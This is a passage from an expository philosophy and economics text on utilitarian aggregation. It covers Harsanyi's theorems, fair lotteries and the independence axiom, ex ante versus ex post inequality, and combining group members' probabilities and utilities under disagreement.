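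Broome prefers the VNM scale for a different reason. He thinks it is the most natural one. Suppose someone accepts one chance of a gain in exchange for two chances of a loss. It is natural to call the gain twice as large as the loss, just as we say an object weighs two pounds if it balances two one-pound weights. Broome knows other scales are possible, but thinks we have no clear prior idea of amounts of good that would count against this one. Bernoulli's hypothesis is then true because of how we constructed the scale. Broome accepts that the choice of scale has moral consequences, since a utilitarian will act on the totals. Someone who thinks a cautious person's gains are larger than this scale shows may not want to choose a scale on naturalness alone.

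Broome and the philosopher Mathias Risse also tried to answer Weymark's charge that the expectational form is arbitrary. Expected utility theory contains more than a ranking, because we can mix lotteries. Cubing the lengths of some rods keeps them in the same order, but only the original lengths add up when we lay the rods end to end. Similarly, the expectational form gives an equal mixture of two lotteries the average of their numbers, and cubing the numbers destroys this property. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, agrees that he and Sen had ignored this feature, but doesn't think it provides a compelling moral reason to use the numbers that preserve it. He also finds that another of Broome's proposals relies on comparisons of preference strength, which the VNM axioms don't provide.

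### The observer who might be anyone

Harsanyi had already given a different argument for utilitarianism in 1953, now known as the impartial observer theorem. In it, an observer ranks lotteries while imagining an equal chance of being each member of the group, with that person's tastes as well as their circumstances. The argument doesn't assume that the group itself has preferences. The observer satisfies the VNM axioms and the Principle of Acceptance. Under that principle, an observer who imagines being a particular person for certain ranks lotteries exactly as that person does.

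Suppose the observer might be the traveller or her original friend, whose utilities for Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff were 0, 3/4 and 1 for her and 1, 1/2 and 0 for him. When imagining being the traveller, the observer shares her preferences, so the observer's utilities must be a positive affine transformation of hers. Say they are 0.6u₁ + 0.2, and that the corresponding utilities for being the friend are 0.2u₂ + 0.4. With an even chance of being either, the observer's expected utility is

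½(0.6u₁ + 0.2) + ½(0.2u₂ + 0.4) = 0.3u₁ + 0.1u₂ + 0.3.

Cardiff gets 0.6 and Bangkok 0.575, so the observer chooses Cardiff. The observer gives the traveller three times the friend's weight, although the observer is equally likely to be either. The weights come from the observer's own preferences about being one person or the other in various situations, so this argument supplies the interpersonal comparisons that the aggregation theorem leaves open. John Rawls used a similar device, the veil of ignorance, but he rejected using expected utility behind it and argued for giving priority to the worst off.

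In another chapter of the volume edited by Fleurbaey and colleagues, John Roemer argues that Harsanyi's observer is not a utilitarian. His example has two people, Alicia and Bogdan, who care only about their own welfare. When either receives cash for sure, their welfare is the square root of the amount. But lotteries excite them, so someone facing a lottery has welfare equal to the square root of the expected cash. They therefore choose whichever lottery has more expected cash, and their VNM utility is the amount of cash.

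Suppose the observer gives Alicia and Bogdan equal weight, and can either give Alicia 100 in cash and Bogdan nothing, or give them 36 each. The observer prefers the first option, because the average cash is 50 rather than 36. But average welfare is 5 under the first option and 6 under the second, so a utilitarian prefers the second. This is the reverse of what happened with Ann and Bob, because VNM utility is now the square of welfare instead of its square root. Roemer argues that the observer can compare Alicia with Bogdan only by multiplying their VNM utilities by fixed numbers, while the correct comparison of their welfare depends on how much cash each already has.

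Harsanyi could object to Roemer's appeal to excitement, since VNM theory leaves out any pleasure in gambling itself. Roemer uses the excitement to explain why people who care only about welfare would choose as Alicia and Bogdan do, but the example works without it. If Alicia were willing to take large risks with her welfare, her VNM utility could still be the square of her welfare, and the observer would still depart from utilitarianism. Greaves's reply applies here too, because Roemer assumes that "welfare" already refers to the square root of cash.

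Another difficulty for the impartial observer theorem is that different observers may give people different weights. Harsanyi claimed that they would agree if they reasoned properly. He argued that differences in preference have causes, and that if we include those causes in the description of each life, everyone will rank the lives in the same way. Broome replies that this confuses what causes a preference with what the preference is about. He would rather be a philosopher than an economist, even knowing that as an economist he would value economics. Many economists would presumably prefer the opposite, and they and Broome would still disagree after the causes of their preferences had been explained.

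Harsanyi used a different method in a practical case. To compare his gain from a new car with a friend's gain from a new sailboat, he proposed to ask how much utility he would get from the boat if he had the friend's skill and sailed as a regular hobby. Broome points out that the answer is an estimate of how much good the boat would do, not a preference about whose life to lead. That estimate relies on an idea of a person's good that doesn't depend on preferences, which is close to what Sen said the theorem lacked.

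## May a group prefer a fair lottery to either of its outcomes?

Harsanyi's theorem requires the group's own ranking to satisfy independence. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected that a fair group would sometimes violate this condition. *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (Epstein and Segal, 1992) retells his example, in which a government has one indivisible good to give to one of two identical people, Ann and Bob. Their claims are equal, so the government doesn't mind which of them gets the good. Yet many people think the government should toss a coin instead of simply picking one of them, because a toss gives both a fair chance.

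Let A be the outcome in which Ann gets the good and B the outcome in which Bob does. Then:

1. A ∼ B, because the claims are equal.
2. ½A + ½A ∼ ½A + ½B, by independence, since we have mixed both sides of line 1 with A.
3. A ∼ ½A + ½B, because an even chance of A or A is just A.

Diamond holds that ½A + ½B ≻ A, which contradicts line 3. A group that agrees with him has no VNM utility function over these lotteries, because the utility of the toss would have to be the average of U(A) and U(B), and an average can't exceed both.

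Other formulas do favour the toss. One is to multiply the members' expected utilities instead of adding them.

| | Ann's expected utility | Bob's expected utility | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give it to Ann | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Give it to Bob | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Toss a fair coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |

If a biased coin gives Ann a chance p, the product is p(1 − p), which is highest when p is ½. Unlike a sum, the product gives the same ranking whatever units we use for each member's utilities. Doubling Bob's utilities, for example, doubles every product. But adding 10 to his utilities can change the ranking, so the group has to agree on a zero for each member. Nash's bargaining solution uses the same product.

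### What is the toss for?

Harsanyi replied in 1975 that a lottery does not make an allocation fairer. He also thought that when we act for other people we must follow "higher standards of rationality" than in our private affairs. Sen answered the next year that he did not believe a higher standard meant following the independence axiom. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) sides with Sen. It points out that under Harsanyi's premises a group cannot be more cautious than its members, which is odd if the group is held to a higher standard.

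Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, defends independence by explaining the appeal of the toss in ways that don't conflict with the axioms. Ann and Bob may care about the procedure, since Bob may mind losing less, and Ann may enjoy winning more, if Bob had a chance. A toss is also an obvious way to break a tie, and it stops a biased official from favouring a friend. To set aside people's feelings about the procedure, Peitler suggests imagining that an unbiased official tosses the coin in secret, and asks whether we would still give up independence in order to prefer the toss.

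Protection against bias has long been part of the case for lotteries. After a ship sank in 1841, a seaman called Holmes helped to throw passengers out of an overloaded longboat. The judge at his trial said that the crew should have drawn lots, partly to put people with equal rights on an equal footing and partly to "guard against partiality and oppression". Only the first reason applies to Peitler's secret toss, but I think it still has some force. If Bob found out years later that the official had decided without a toss, he could complain that he had been given no chance, but he could hardly make that complaint about a secret toss.

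Peitler also cites the American Arbitration Association's claim that it decides clearly for one party in over 94.5% of cases. This is weak evidence about Diamond's example, because the two sides in a commercial dispute seldom have exactly equal claims.

### Describing the outcomes more fully

Broome accepts that fairness matters and still keeps the independence axiom. As with Maurice's cowardice, he would describe the outcomes more fully, so that "Ann won a fair toss" is a different outcome from "the government gave it to Ann". Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, argues similarly that if a fair chance is valuable, a table that gives the loser 0 with or without a toss omits that value.

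Suppose being passed over without a chance lowers a person's utility by 0.2. Total utility is then 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 if the good goes straight to Ann, and 1 if a coin is tossed, however it lands. The group prefers the toss without violating independence, because A and B are no longer possible results of the toss.

*VNM expected utility theory* discusses the same move for a parent who can give a car to her son (S) or her daughter (D). She is indifferent between S and D but prefers a coin toss to either. The post suggests treating S and D as slightly better outcomes, S′ and D′, when a toss decides between them. It concedes that this undermines the VNM theorem, which assumes that the source of the chances doesn't matter to the agent. The axioms also require the parent to rank S′ for certain, which raises the same difficulty as tea won on an even chance. We can perhaps read "S′ for certain" as her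 position once the coin has landed in her son's favour.

The theorem still constrains her a little. If S and D have utility 1, S′ and D′ have 1.01 and no car has 0, she must accept up to about a 1% chance of no car to get a fair toss. But a 60–40 coin produces another pair of outcomes, and the axioms don't connect their utilities to those of S′ and D′, so she could prefer the 60–40 coin to the fair one without violating anything. Fleurbaey (2006), in *Assessing risky social decisions*, calls this a classical dilemma, because enriching the outcomes saves independence but the axiom then "loses its bite".

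Harsanyi's theorem also assumes Pareto indifference. If the children don't care how the parent decides, each is indifferent between D and D′, so she must be too. The extra value must therefore be a benefit to the children. Broome includes fairness in the measure of each person's good. In a less controversial version, which Fleurbaey takes from Deschamps and Gevers, good prospects improve people's lives while they wait to learn the result. This version gives no value to a toss that nobody hears about, such as one that decides who receives a prize by post without explanation.

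The forum post also suggests reading VNM indifference as the lack of a strong preference. The parent may then favour the toss, so long as she would not give up anything comparable for it. For instance, she would not accept a lottery with a 49% chance of S, a 49% chance of D and a 2% chance of no car. This makes fairness a tie-breaker, which is less than Diamond wanted if he thought a fair chance was worth some sacrifice.

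### After the coin has landed

*Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (Machina 1989) describes a mother with one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She prefers tossing a coin to giving the treat to either child directly. She tosses the coin and Abigail wins. Benjamin then asks for another toss, and he can argue that his mother herself prefers a toss to giving Abigail the treat. If she agrees each time, the loser can keep asking, and neither child ever gets the treat.

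The mother answers that Benjamin has had his chance. On Machina's view, a risk that someone has borne still matters after it has failed to come about. Epstein and Segal turn this into a rule that, after the toss, the mother should compare complete plans, including what would have happened if the coin had landed the other way. Under the original plan, each child had a chance of ½, so the product of the chances is 0.25. Under a plan to toss again only if Abigail wins, Abigail's chance is ¼ and Benjamin's is ¾, so the product is 0.1875. The original plan has the higher product, so the mother gives Abigail the treat.

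They show what goes wrong without the rule in an example with two people and two goods. One unit of health is worth 10 to whoever gets it. There are also two units of money, and a person gets 2 from one unit or 3 from both. A group that maximizes the product of expected utilities will plan to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money, so that each expects 7. But once someone has won the health, dividing the money equally gives a product of 12 × 2 = 24, while giving it all to the loser gives 10 × 3 = 30. If the group recalculates then, it will break its promise and give the loser all the money. If everyone expects this, each person's expected utility before the toss is only 6.5. Under Epstein and Segal's rule, the group keeps to the plan, so each person expects 7 instead.

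The drawback is that the group's choice depends on options that are no longer open, which violates Decision-Tree Separability. The economist Peter Hammond used a similar principle, along with consistency over time, to defend expected utility for groups. But as we saw with the companions' promise about Amsterdam, it is less convincing for groups than for individuals.

If past chances count, we also need to know how far back to look. Harsanyi asked why a lottery run by officials should be fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature". Few people would want a government to reshuffle everyone's genes at random, although that would be a lottery too. Epstein and Segal reply that nature has in effect already tossed the coin, so another toss need not be preferable under their theory. But they admit that the theory leaves open when the history begins and how much weight each person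 has at that point. If Machina's mother starts the history before her children were born, she could give the treat to the elder and say that the lottery of birth order was enough.

### Theories that keep the preference

Epstein and Segal give up independence for the group but keep expected utility for its members. They assume continuity and strong Pareto, and add two conditions for cases where the group is indifferent between P and Q:

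- Mixture symmetry: the group is indifferent between pP + (1 − p)Q and (1 − p)P + pQ. A coin that favours Ann by 2 to 1 is as good as one that favours Bob by 2 to 1.
- Randomization preference: if one member strictly prefers P and another strictly prefers Q, the group strictly prefers an even chance of P or Q to either.

They prove that a group satisfies all these conditions if and only if it ranks lotteries by a quadratic function of its members' expected utilities, which is a weighted sum of the utilities, their squares and their pairwise products. The function must increase with each member's utility and rank mixtures as highly as the second condition requires.

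For two members whom the group treats alike, one such function is

W = λ(u₁² + u₂²) + 2u₁u₂,

where the utilities are positive or zero and λ is at least 0 but less than 1. In Diamond's example, giving the good to Ann scores λ and the toss scores (1 + λ)/2, which is always higher. When λ is 0, W is twice the product. As λ approaches 1, W approaches (u₁ + u₂)², which ranks lotteries exactly as the sum does, and the advantage of the toss disappears. So λ controls how much the group cares about equal chances, and the conditions don't determine its value.

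Geometric rationality, a proposal from 2022, ranks lotteries by the geometric average of the members' expected utilities. With equal weights, this gives the same ranking as multiplying the expected utilities together. Its main example is a married couple choosing where to live. She prefers Atlanta and he prefers Boston, but there is an 80% chance that he will get a job in California, where he would much rather live than in either city. Suppose California is worth 2 to her and 10 to him, and the other utilities are as follows.

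| | Her expected utility | His expected utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Boston | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 80% California, otherwise Atlanta | 2.2 | 8.4 | 18.48 |
| 80% California, otherwise Boston | 2 | 8.8 | 17.6 |

Without the chance of moving to California, they would choose Boston. With it, they plan to move to Atlanta if the job falls through, because he has already had a good chance of getting what he wants. This violates independence, because both plans include the same 80% chance of California. If the job does fall through, someone could offer them Boston for a small fee, but they will refuse if they stick to the plan. The example assumes that he can't compensate her. If he could pay her enough to make up for living in Boston, both might prefer Boston with the payment to Atlanta.

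Another way to keep the toss is to combine the members' choices instead of asking for a group preference. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey, 2024) takes this approach. Its Pareto condition requires, among other things, that if every member would choose one option more often than another, the planner does too. The planner's probability of choosing each option is a weighted average of the members' probabilities of choosing it. Ann would always choose A and Bob would always choose B, so with equal weights the planner chooses each half the time. This requires no comparison of how strongly they feel. But if we add a compromise worth 0.95 to both, Ann and Bob still choose their favourites, so the planner never picks the compromise.

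### Before or after chance has acted

A group can assess inequality ex ante or ex post. The ex ante approach calculates each member's expected utility and then compares the members. The ex post approach judges the inequality in each possible outcome and then takes the expected value of those judgments. Fleurbaey compares the two approaches in a 2006 paper, using three lotteries that depend on a single coin toss. The scores below come from applying the worst-off rule first ex ante and then ex post.

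| | Heads: Ann, Bob | Tails: Ann, Bob | Ex ante score | Ex post score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann wins | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One wins | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Both or neither win | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Expected total utility is 1 in every row, so a utilitarian is indifferent among all three, but many people would say each row is better than the one above it. The ex ante approach ranks the toss above giving the prize to Ann, but it violates independence. The ex post approach satisfies the VNM axioms but ranks the toss no higher than giving Ann the prize. It also ranks the last row above the middle one, although Ann and Bob each have an even chance in both, so it violates Pareto indifference. It can even overrule a strict preference that every member shares, as the worst-off rule did earlier. Averaging the two scores gives the intuitive order, but Fleurbaey (2009) objects that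 this combines the drawbacks of both approaches.

The intuition behind the last row is less secure when lives are at stake. The decision analyst Ralph Keeney observed that many people would rather accept one certain death than an even chance of two deaths or none. Fleurbaey suspects that this preference is a mistake, since the same people would presumably prefer an even chance that everyone gains $10 to a certainty that only one person does.

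His strongest case against the ex ante approach is about climate change. Suppose two regions each have a utility of 5, and a change will raise one to 11 and lower the other to 0, with each equally likely to be the one that gains. Each region expects 5.5, so a group that looks only at expected utilities welcomes the change. But the group also thinks that 11 and 0 is worse than 5 each, so it is certain to regret the result. If it refuses the change, it overrules a preference that both regions share.

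Fleurbaey would refuse the change. He imagines an impartial observer who knows which region will gain. This observer would oppose the change whichever region it was, so he concludes that we should oppose it too, even though we don't know which it is. He applies the same argument to Diamond's coin. Either Ann or Bob will win, and an impartial observer who knew the winner's name would not care which of them it was. But an observer who already knows the outcome has no use for chances and could never give anyone a fair one. A defender of Diamond can therefore accept the observer's advice about the climate without accepting it about the coin. Fleurbaey does allow that a toss can be useful for ensuring that Ann doesn't win because she is "the niece of the king's butler".

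Fleurbaey (2010), the published version of the 2009 paper, defends a criterion that replaces each outcome with its equally distributed equivalent. This is the utility level that would be exactly as good as the actual distribution if everyone had it. The group then maximises the expected value of that level. Suppose the equivalent is the square of the average square root of the two people's utilities, so that 16 for one person and 0 for the other is as good as 4 for each. Each row of the table below compares the lottery shown with a certain 5 for both people.

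| Lottery | Each member's expected utility | Expected sum of square roots (certain 5: about 4.5) | Expected equivalent (certain 5: 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both get 16 or both get 0 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| One gets 16 and the other 0 | 8 | 4 | 4 |

In the first row there is no inequality whichever way the coin lands, and Fleurbaey's criterion accepts the lottery, as both members want. Adding square roots would overrule them for no obvious reason. In the second row his criterion still overrules them, because inequality is certain to follow. The criterion satisfies the VNM axioms, but like any ex post rule it gives no value to Diamond's toss. It also makes it harder to judge a policy by looking only at the people it affects. A group choosing for present and future generations may have to consider how well off people who have already died were.

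## What happens when members disagree about probabilities?

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that members agree about probabilities. Ann and Bob could argue about whether a coin toss treated them fairly, but they agreed that heads and tails were equally likely. Real groups often lack this kind of agreement. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) point out in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* that everyone wants peace and prosperity, but people differ widely about how to get them.

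Describing disagreements about probabilities requires subjective expected utility, in which members use their own probabilities. A group's preferences can fit this theory too, but if its members differ enough, the group can respect all their unanimous preferences only by adopting one member's preferences.

### Why the group must follow one member

Our traveller's utilities for Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff were 0, 3/4 and 1, and her original friend's were 1, 1/2 and 0. Suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance of rain tomorrow and he thinks there is a 20% chance, although the weather makes no difference to their holiday. They can book Bangkok, or they can go to Cardiff if it rains and Amsterdam if it doesn't.

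| | Her expected utility | His expected utility | Total if it rains | Total if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangkok | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Let the weather decide | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |

Both friends prefer to let the weather decide. But the sum of their utilities is higher for Bangkok whether or not it rains, so a group that goes by that sum prefers Bangkok whatever probability it gives to rain, and has to overrule them both.

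Now suppose the group never overrules its members when they agree. We can mix acts as we mix lotteries, so the proof of Harsanyi's theorem still works, and the group's value for an act is a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities. With equal weights, the outcome if it rains contributes 0.8 times her utility plus 0.2 times his, and the outcome if it stays dry contributes 0.2 times hers plus 0.8 times his.

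| Value to the group of visiting | Amsterdam | Bangkok | Cardiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| if it rains | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| if it stays dry | 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.2 |

The group now likes Cardiff best if it rains and Amsterdam best if it doesn't, although neither friend's tastes depend on the weather. In effect, the weights shift towards whichever friend predicted the weather better. Subjective expected utility doesn't allow this, because it requires the same utility function whether or not it rains.

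Unequal weights don't help. If her weight is w₁ and his is w₂, the ratio of her influence to his is 4w₁ to w₂ if it rains, and w₁ to 4w₂ if it doesn't. These ratios are the same only when one weight is zero. If his weight is zero, the group has her utilities and her probability for rain.

In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values* (1979), Hylland and Zeckhauser considered procedures that form the group's probabilities from the members' probabilities alone, and its utilities from the members' utilities alone. They proved that if such a procedure adopts any probabilities that all the members share, and always leads to a Pareto-optimal decision, then one member dictates the group's probabilities.

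Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, did not require this separation. He took a fixed set of members who satisfy Savage's axioms and asked what the group could prefer if it satisfied them too. Under the weaker Pareto conditions, the group can only follow a dictator. Even a dictatorship fails under strong Pareto, because the group would have to take account of the other members whenever the dictator was indifferent.

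Both of Mongin's results assume that the members are varied enough. Two people are varied enough if their probabilities differ and neither utility function is a rescaled version of the other, even with the sign reversed. Larger groups can have exceptions. Suppose a group has four members, one for each combination of the two friends' tastes and their two beliefs about rain. If the group averages the members' probabilities and adds their utilities, it will never overrule a unanimous preference. This works because each taste is paired equally often with each belief, which is unlikely in a real group.

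Another way out is to let the group's utilities vary with the state, as the two friends' group did with the weather. Mongin shows in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* that a group can then satisfy every version of the Pareto condition while giving all its members positive weight. But, as in the umbrella example, its preferences no longer determine its probabilities. One way to recover them is to ask how an agent would choose if it held some other, stated probabilities. Mongin finds that the problem returns if the group must also respect unanimity in these hypothetical choices. In any set of states where the members' tastes are varied enough, one member dictates the group's relative probabilities for those states.

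### The duel

It is not obvious that a group should want to respect all these unanimous preferences. Gilboa and colleagues imagine two gentlemen who have agreed to fight a duel at dawn, although either can still back down. Each gives winning a utility of 1, no duel 0 and losing, which is fatal, −5. Each also believes that he has an 85% chance of winning, so each expects

0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × (−5) = 0.10

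from the duel. That is more than 0, so both prefer to fight. If they both thought the chances were even, each would expect

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2

and neither would fight.

A gentleman wants to fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 5/6. They can't both have a chance that high, so if they agreed on the probabilities, at least one would not want to fight. But if both want to fight, the full Pareto condition requires the group to rank the duel above no duel, even though adding their utilities gives 1 − 5 = −4 whoever wins.

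Gilboa and colleagues claim that society should not treat the two gentlemen's agreement to duel as a reason to approve of the duel. They don't conclude that anyone should stop it, so someone who thinks adults should be free to take such risks can accept the claim and still let them fight.

### Spurious unanimity

Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997, calls an agreement like this spurious unanimity, because the members share a preference but have conflicting reasons for it. His example is a poor country whose people all want a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some want their old way of life to end and expect the bridge to end it, while the rest want to keep that way of life and expect the bridge to add only a little convenience. Mongin thinks an international organization should not cite their unanimity as a reason to pay for the bridge.

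He argues that someone who judges on the group's behalf needs reasons for ranking one option above another. These have to come from the members' own reasons, because the bare fact that people prefer an option is not a reason to rank it higher. When the members' reasons conflict, the judge needs a way to choose between them, which the Pareto condition doesn't provide. This argument doesn't assume that the group has subjective expected utility preferences, so it can persuade people who don't think a group needs them.

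In Savage's theory, any difference in probabilities, even one smaller than the gentlemen's, is enough for spurious unanimity, provided the members rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways. Suppose the traveller thinks the chance of rain is 55% and her friend thinks it is 52%. They agree that a certain wheel has a 93% chance of stopping on red, whatever the weather. She then gives rain and red together a probability of about 51%, while he gives it about 48%, so they disagree about whether it is more likely than not. Both would therefore rather go to Cardiff if it rains and the wheel stops on red, and to Amsterdam otherwise, than the other way round.

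Mongin extends his criticism to cases without uncertainty. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will both end the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. One group wants only the first effect and the other wants only the second, but each thinks the bridge is worth having on balance. Mongin says the judge still need not endorse it. This is harder to accept, because nobody in this second bridge case is wrong about the facts, and every positively weighted sum of their utilities favours the bridge. In the duel, the two duellists can't both be right about their chances, and finding out the truth would change at least one mind.

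### Agreement about the chances

Gilboa and colleagues apply the Pareto condition only when members agree on the relevant probabilities. They call an act a lottery if all members agree on the probability of each of its possible outcomes, and they require the group to be indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. This restricted condition doesn't apply to the duel, because the gentlemen disagree about who will probably win.

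They prove that a group with subjective expected utility preferences satisfies this condition if and only if:

- its utility function is a linear combination of the members' utility functions, plus a constant
- its probability for every event is a linear combination of the members' probabilities, with coefficients that add up to 1.

The result for utilities is Harsanyi's theorem, applied to the acts that count as lotteries. The result for probabilities is more surprising, since the condition applies only when members agree on the probabilities. The proof starts with an event E to which every member gives probability ½. Suppose the group gives it more than ½. Choose two outcomes x and y such that the group prefers x, and compare getting x if E happens and y otherwise with getting y if E happens and x otherwise. Each member thinks both acts give an even chance of x or y, and so is indifferent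 between them. The group prefers the first act, which violates the condition, so it must also give E probability ½.

From this, Gilboa and colleagues show that the members' probabilities for any event determine the group's. They then show that the group's probability preserves mixtures and is therefore a weighted sum of the members' probabilities, much as in the proof of Harsanyi's theorem.

The weights on beliefs need not match the weights on tastes. If the traveller is a meteorologist, the group could adopt her probability for rain and still count both friends' utilities equally. The theorem even permits negative weights and dictators, though Gilboa and colleagues explain that stronger conditions can rule out negative weights or require every weight to be positive. Brandl adds conditions on how the group's preferences change when its members' preferences do. The only rule that satisfies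 them averages the members' probabilities equally and adds their utilities, each scaled from 0 to 1.

Gilboa and colleagues also see a political reason to welcome their theorem. If nobody could combine people's preferences, a president who won by a small majority might feel free to ignore everyone outside it. They argue that the impossibility result depends on a condition we have good reason to reject.

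### When everyone learns something

Averaging probabilities causes trouble when new evidence arrives. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, shows this with a duel that has three possible states.

| | First man is stronger | Second man is stronger | Second man has a better weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| First man's probabilities | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Second man's probabilities | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
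| Average | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The first man wins only in the first state. Now both men learn that the second has no better weapon. If the group updates its average in the usual way, its probability that the first man will win becomes 0.50/0.60, or about 0.83. But if the men update their own probabilities before the group averages them, they get about 0.94 and 0.50, which average 0.72. Dietrich gives the men slightly different utilities from those in the original duel, so that the group favours fighting when this probability is above 0.8. The group therefore favours the duel only if it averages before updating.

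Geometric averaging avoids this. With equal weights, the group multiplies the two men's probabilities for each state, takes the square root, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The first man's chance of winning is then about 0.80 whether the group averages or updates first, which is just high enough for the group to favour the duel. Dietrich proves that if a group has subjective expected utility preferences, always updates in the usual way, and satisfies continuity and a very weak Pareto condition, it must combine utilities by a weighted sum and probabilities by a weighted geometric average. His Pareto condition applies only when the members agree about the probability of every event. The theorem does not cover cases with exactly two states.

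### When members know different things

Dietrich's rule for updating covers evidence that everybody receives. Mongin describes a case where the members have separate evidence. His case counts against accepting a probability even when all the members share it. Suppose 10% of the balls in an urn are white and the rest are black. Ann and Bob each draw a ball in private and put it back, then state their probability that the number of white balls drawn is even (zero or two). Someone who drew white thinks the number is even only if the other person also drew white, so they say 10%, while someone who drew black says 90%.

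If Ann and Bob both say 10%, each must have drawn a white ball, so the total is certainly even, although their probabilities average 10%. If they had heard each other's answers, they would have worked this out and changed them to 100%, and the group could then have agreed with them.

When members have private evidence, the restricted Pareto condition can also lead to bad choices. Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, illustrate this problem, which Mongin and Pivato named "complementary ignorance" in 2020. A medical case with two doctors, Ann and Bob, has the same structure. A patient's illness has one of three causes. Ann's test has ruled out the second cause, and Bob's has ruled out the first.

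| | First cause | Second cause | Third cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's probability | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Bob's probability | 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Treatment A | cures | cures | fails |
| Treatment B | fails | fails | cures |

Both doctors want to cure the patient, and both think treatment A has a 3/4 chance of doing so. Because they agree about the outcomes and probabilities, the restricted Pareto condition applies and requires the group to prefer treatment A. But the two tests together show that the illness has the third cause, which only treatment B cures. Pivato and Tchouante point out that anyone who knew the doctors' beliefs well enough to apply the condition would also know enough to combine their information.

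Geometric averaging gets this case right, because it gives zero probability to any cause that either doctor has ruled out. It also solves the urn problem if the states describe which balls Ann and Bob drew. It does less well when evidence is only suggestive. Suppose two doctors initially give a disease a probability of 50%, and each moves to 80% after a separate, independent test. Together, the two tests support a probability of about 94%, but if the states record only whether the patient has the disease, both kinds of average leave the group at 80%.

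### Combining tastes without combining beliefs

Pivato and Tchouante conclude that one theorem should not settle both how a group weighs its members' interests and what the group believes. They regard weighing interests as an ethical problem and forming beliefs as a problem about evidence, and see no reason to expect the same conditions to solve both.

To separate out the ethical problem, they look for events whose probabilities people agree on even when their other beliefs differ. Ann and Bob may have very different expectations about tomorrow's temperature. But if their probabilities are spread smoothly over the possible temperatures, both will give about a one in ten chance that the sixth decimal place is a 7. Their probabilities get even closer for later decimal places. The mathematician Henri Poincaré used the same idea to explain why people agree about the probabilities on a roulette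 wheel without understanding exactly how the wheel works.

Pivato and Tchouante apply a Pareto condition only to acts that depend on events like these. If all the members prefer one such act to another once we go far enough along the decimal places, the group must not have the opposite preference. They prove that, under mild conditions, the condition holds if and only if the group's utility function is a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, with no negative weights, plus a constant. This doesn't restrict the group's beliefs about ordinary events.

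This condition is much less vulnerable to complementary ignorance. Learning that tomorrow will be cold changes what Ann expects the temperature to be, but it barely changes her probabilities for its distant decimal places, so private evidence can't easily create an accidental agreement about them.

The theorem recovers Harsanyi's weighted sum by using something close to his lotteries, even though people disagree about probabilities. It lets the group assign rain a probability that no member finds believable. Pivato and Tchouante offer a separate condition for beliefs, which applies when an act has only two possible outcomes and everyone ranks those outcomes the same way. If the group and its members all have subjective expected utility preferences, this condition makes the group's probabilities a weighted average of its members' probabilities, without restricting the group's utilities. But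 the condition also applies to the two doctors, and again selects treatment A. A group that expects its members to have private evidence may do better to adopt only the condition on tastes and choose its probabilities another way.

### Sets of probabilities

The results so far mostly assume that each member has an exact probability for every event. Members who are less certain may find it easier to agree. In Truman Bewley's theory, an agent considers a set of probabilities plausible, and ranks one act at least as high as another only if the first act's expected utility is at least as high under every probability in the set. Such an agent leaves some pairs of acts unranked, like the groups that ranked options only by unanimity.

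Danan, Gajdos, Hill and Tallon (2016) worked out what the full Pareto condition implies for such agents. Nakamura explains their result in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025). The group's utility function is again a weighted sum of the members', and every probability in the group's set must also belong to the set of each member with a positive weight. The group can therefore give everyone a positive weight only if all the members' sets have a probability in common.

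The duel shows why it helps if the members' sets of probabilities overlap. Suppose each gentleman thinks his own chance of winning is somewhere between 45% and 90%. Both sets then include an even chance, at which neither wants to fight, so neither prefers the duel and there is no spurious unanimity. More generally, if the members share a plausible probability, any unanimous preference must hold when we calculate everyone's expected utility with it. A weighted sum of those expected utilities then agrees with that preference.

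Nakamura asks whether it helps to let plausibility come in degrees. In his model, an agent gives each probability distribution p a number c(p), which is 0 for the distributions it finds most plausible and higher for the others. It ranks act f at least as high as act g if, for every p,

expected utility of f under p + c(p) ≥ expected utility of g under p.

A less plausible distribution p gets a larger allowance c(p), so it can block a preference for f only if f's expected utility under p is much lower than the alternative's. The model lets preferences violate transitivity and independence as well as completeness, so its conditions on a group are much weaker than those of subjective expected utility.

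Even so, Nakamura proves that the group can give every member a positive weight only if some distribution is most plausible to all of them. His proof assumes that each member has a preference between two outcomes that everyone else is indifferent between. If Ann has weight w, the group's utility differences between acts that involve only her two outcomes are w times hers. For the group to share her preferences between these acts, its allowance for each distribution must therefore be at least w times hers. But the group must have an allowance of 0 for some distribution, so Ann's allowance for it must also be 0, as must that of every other member with a positive weight.

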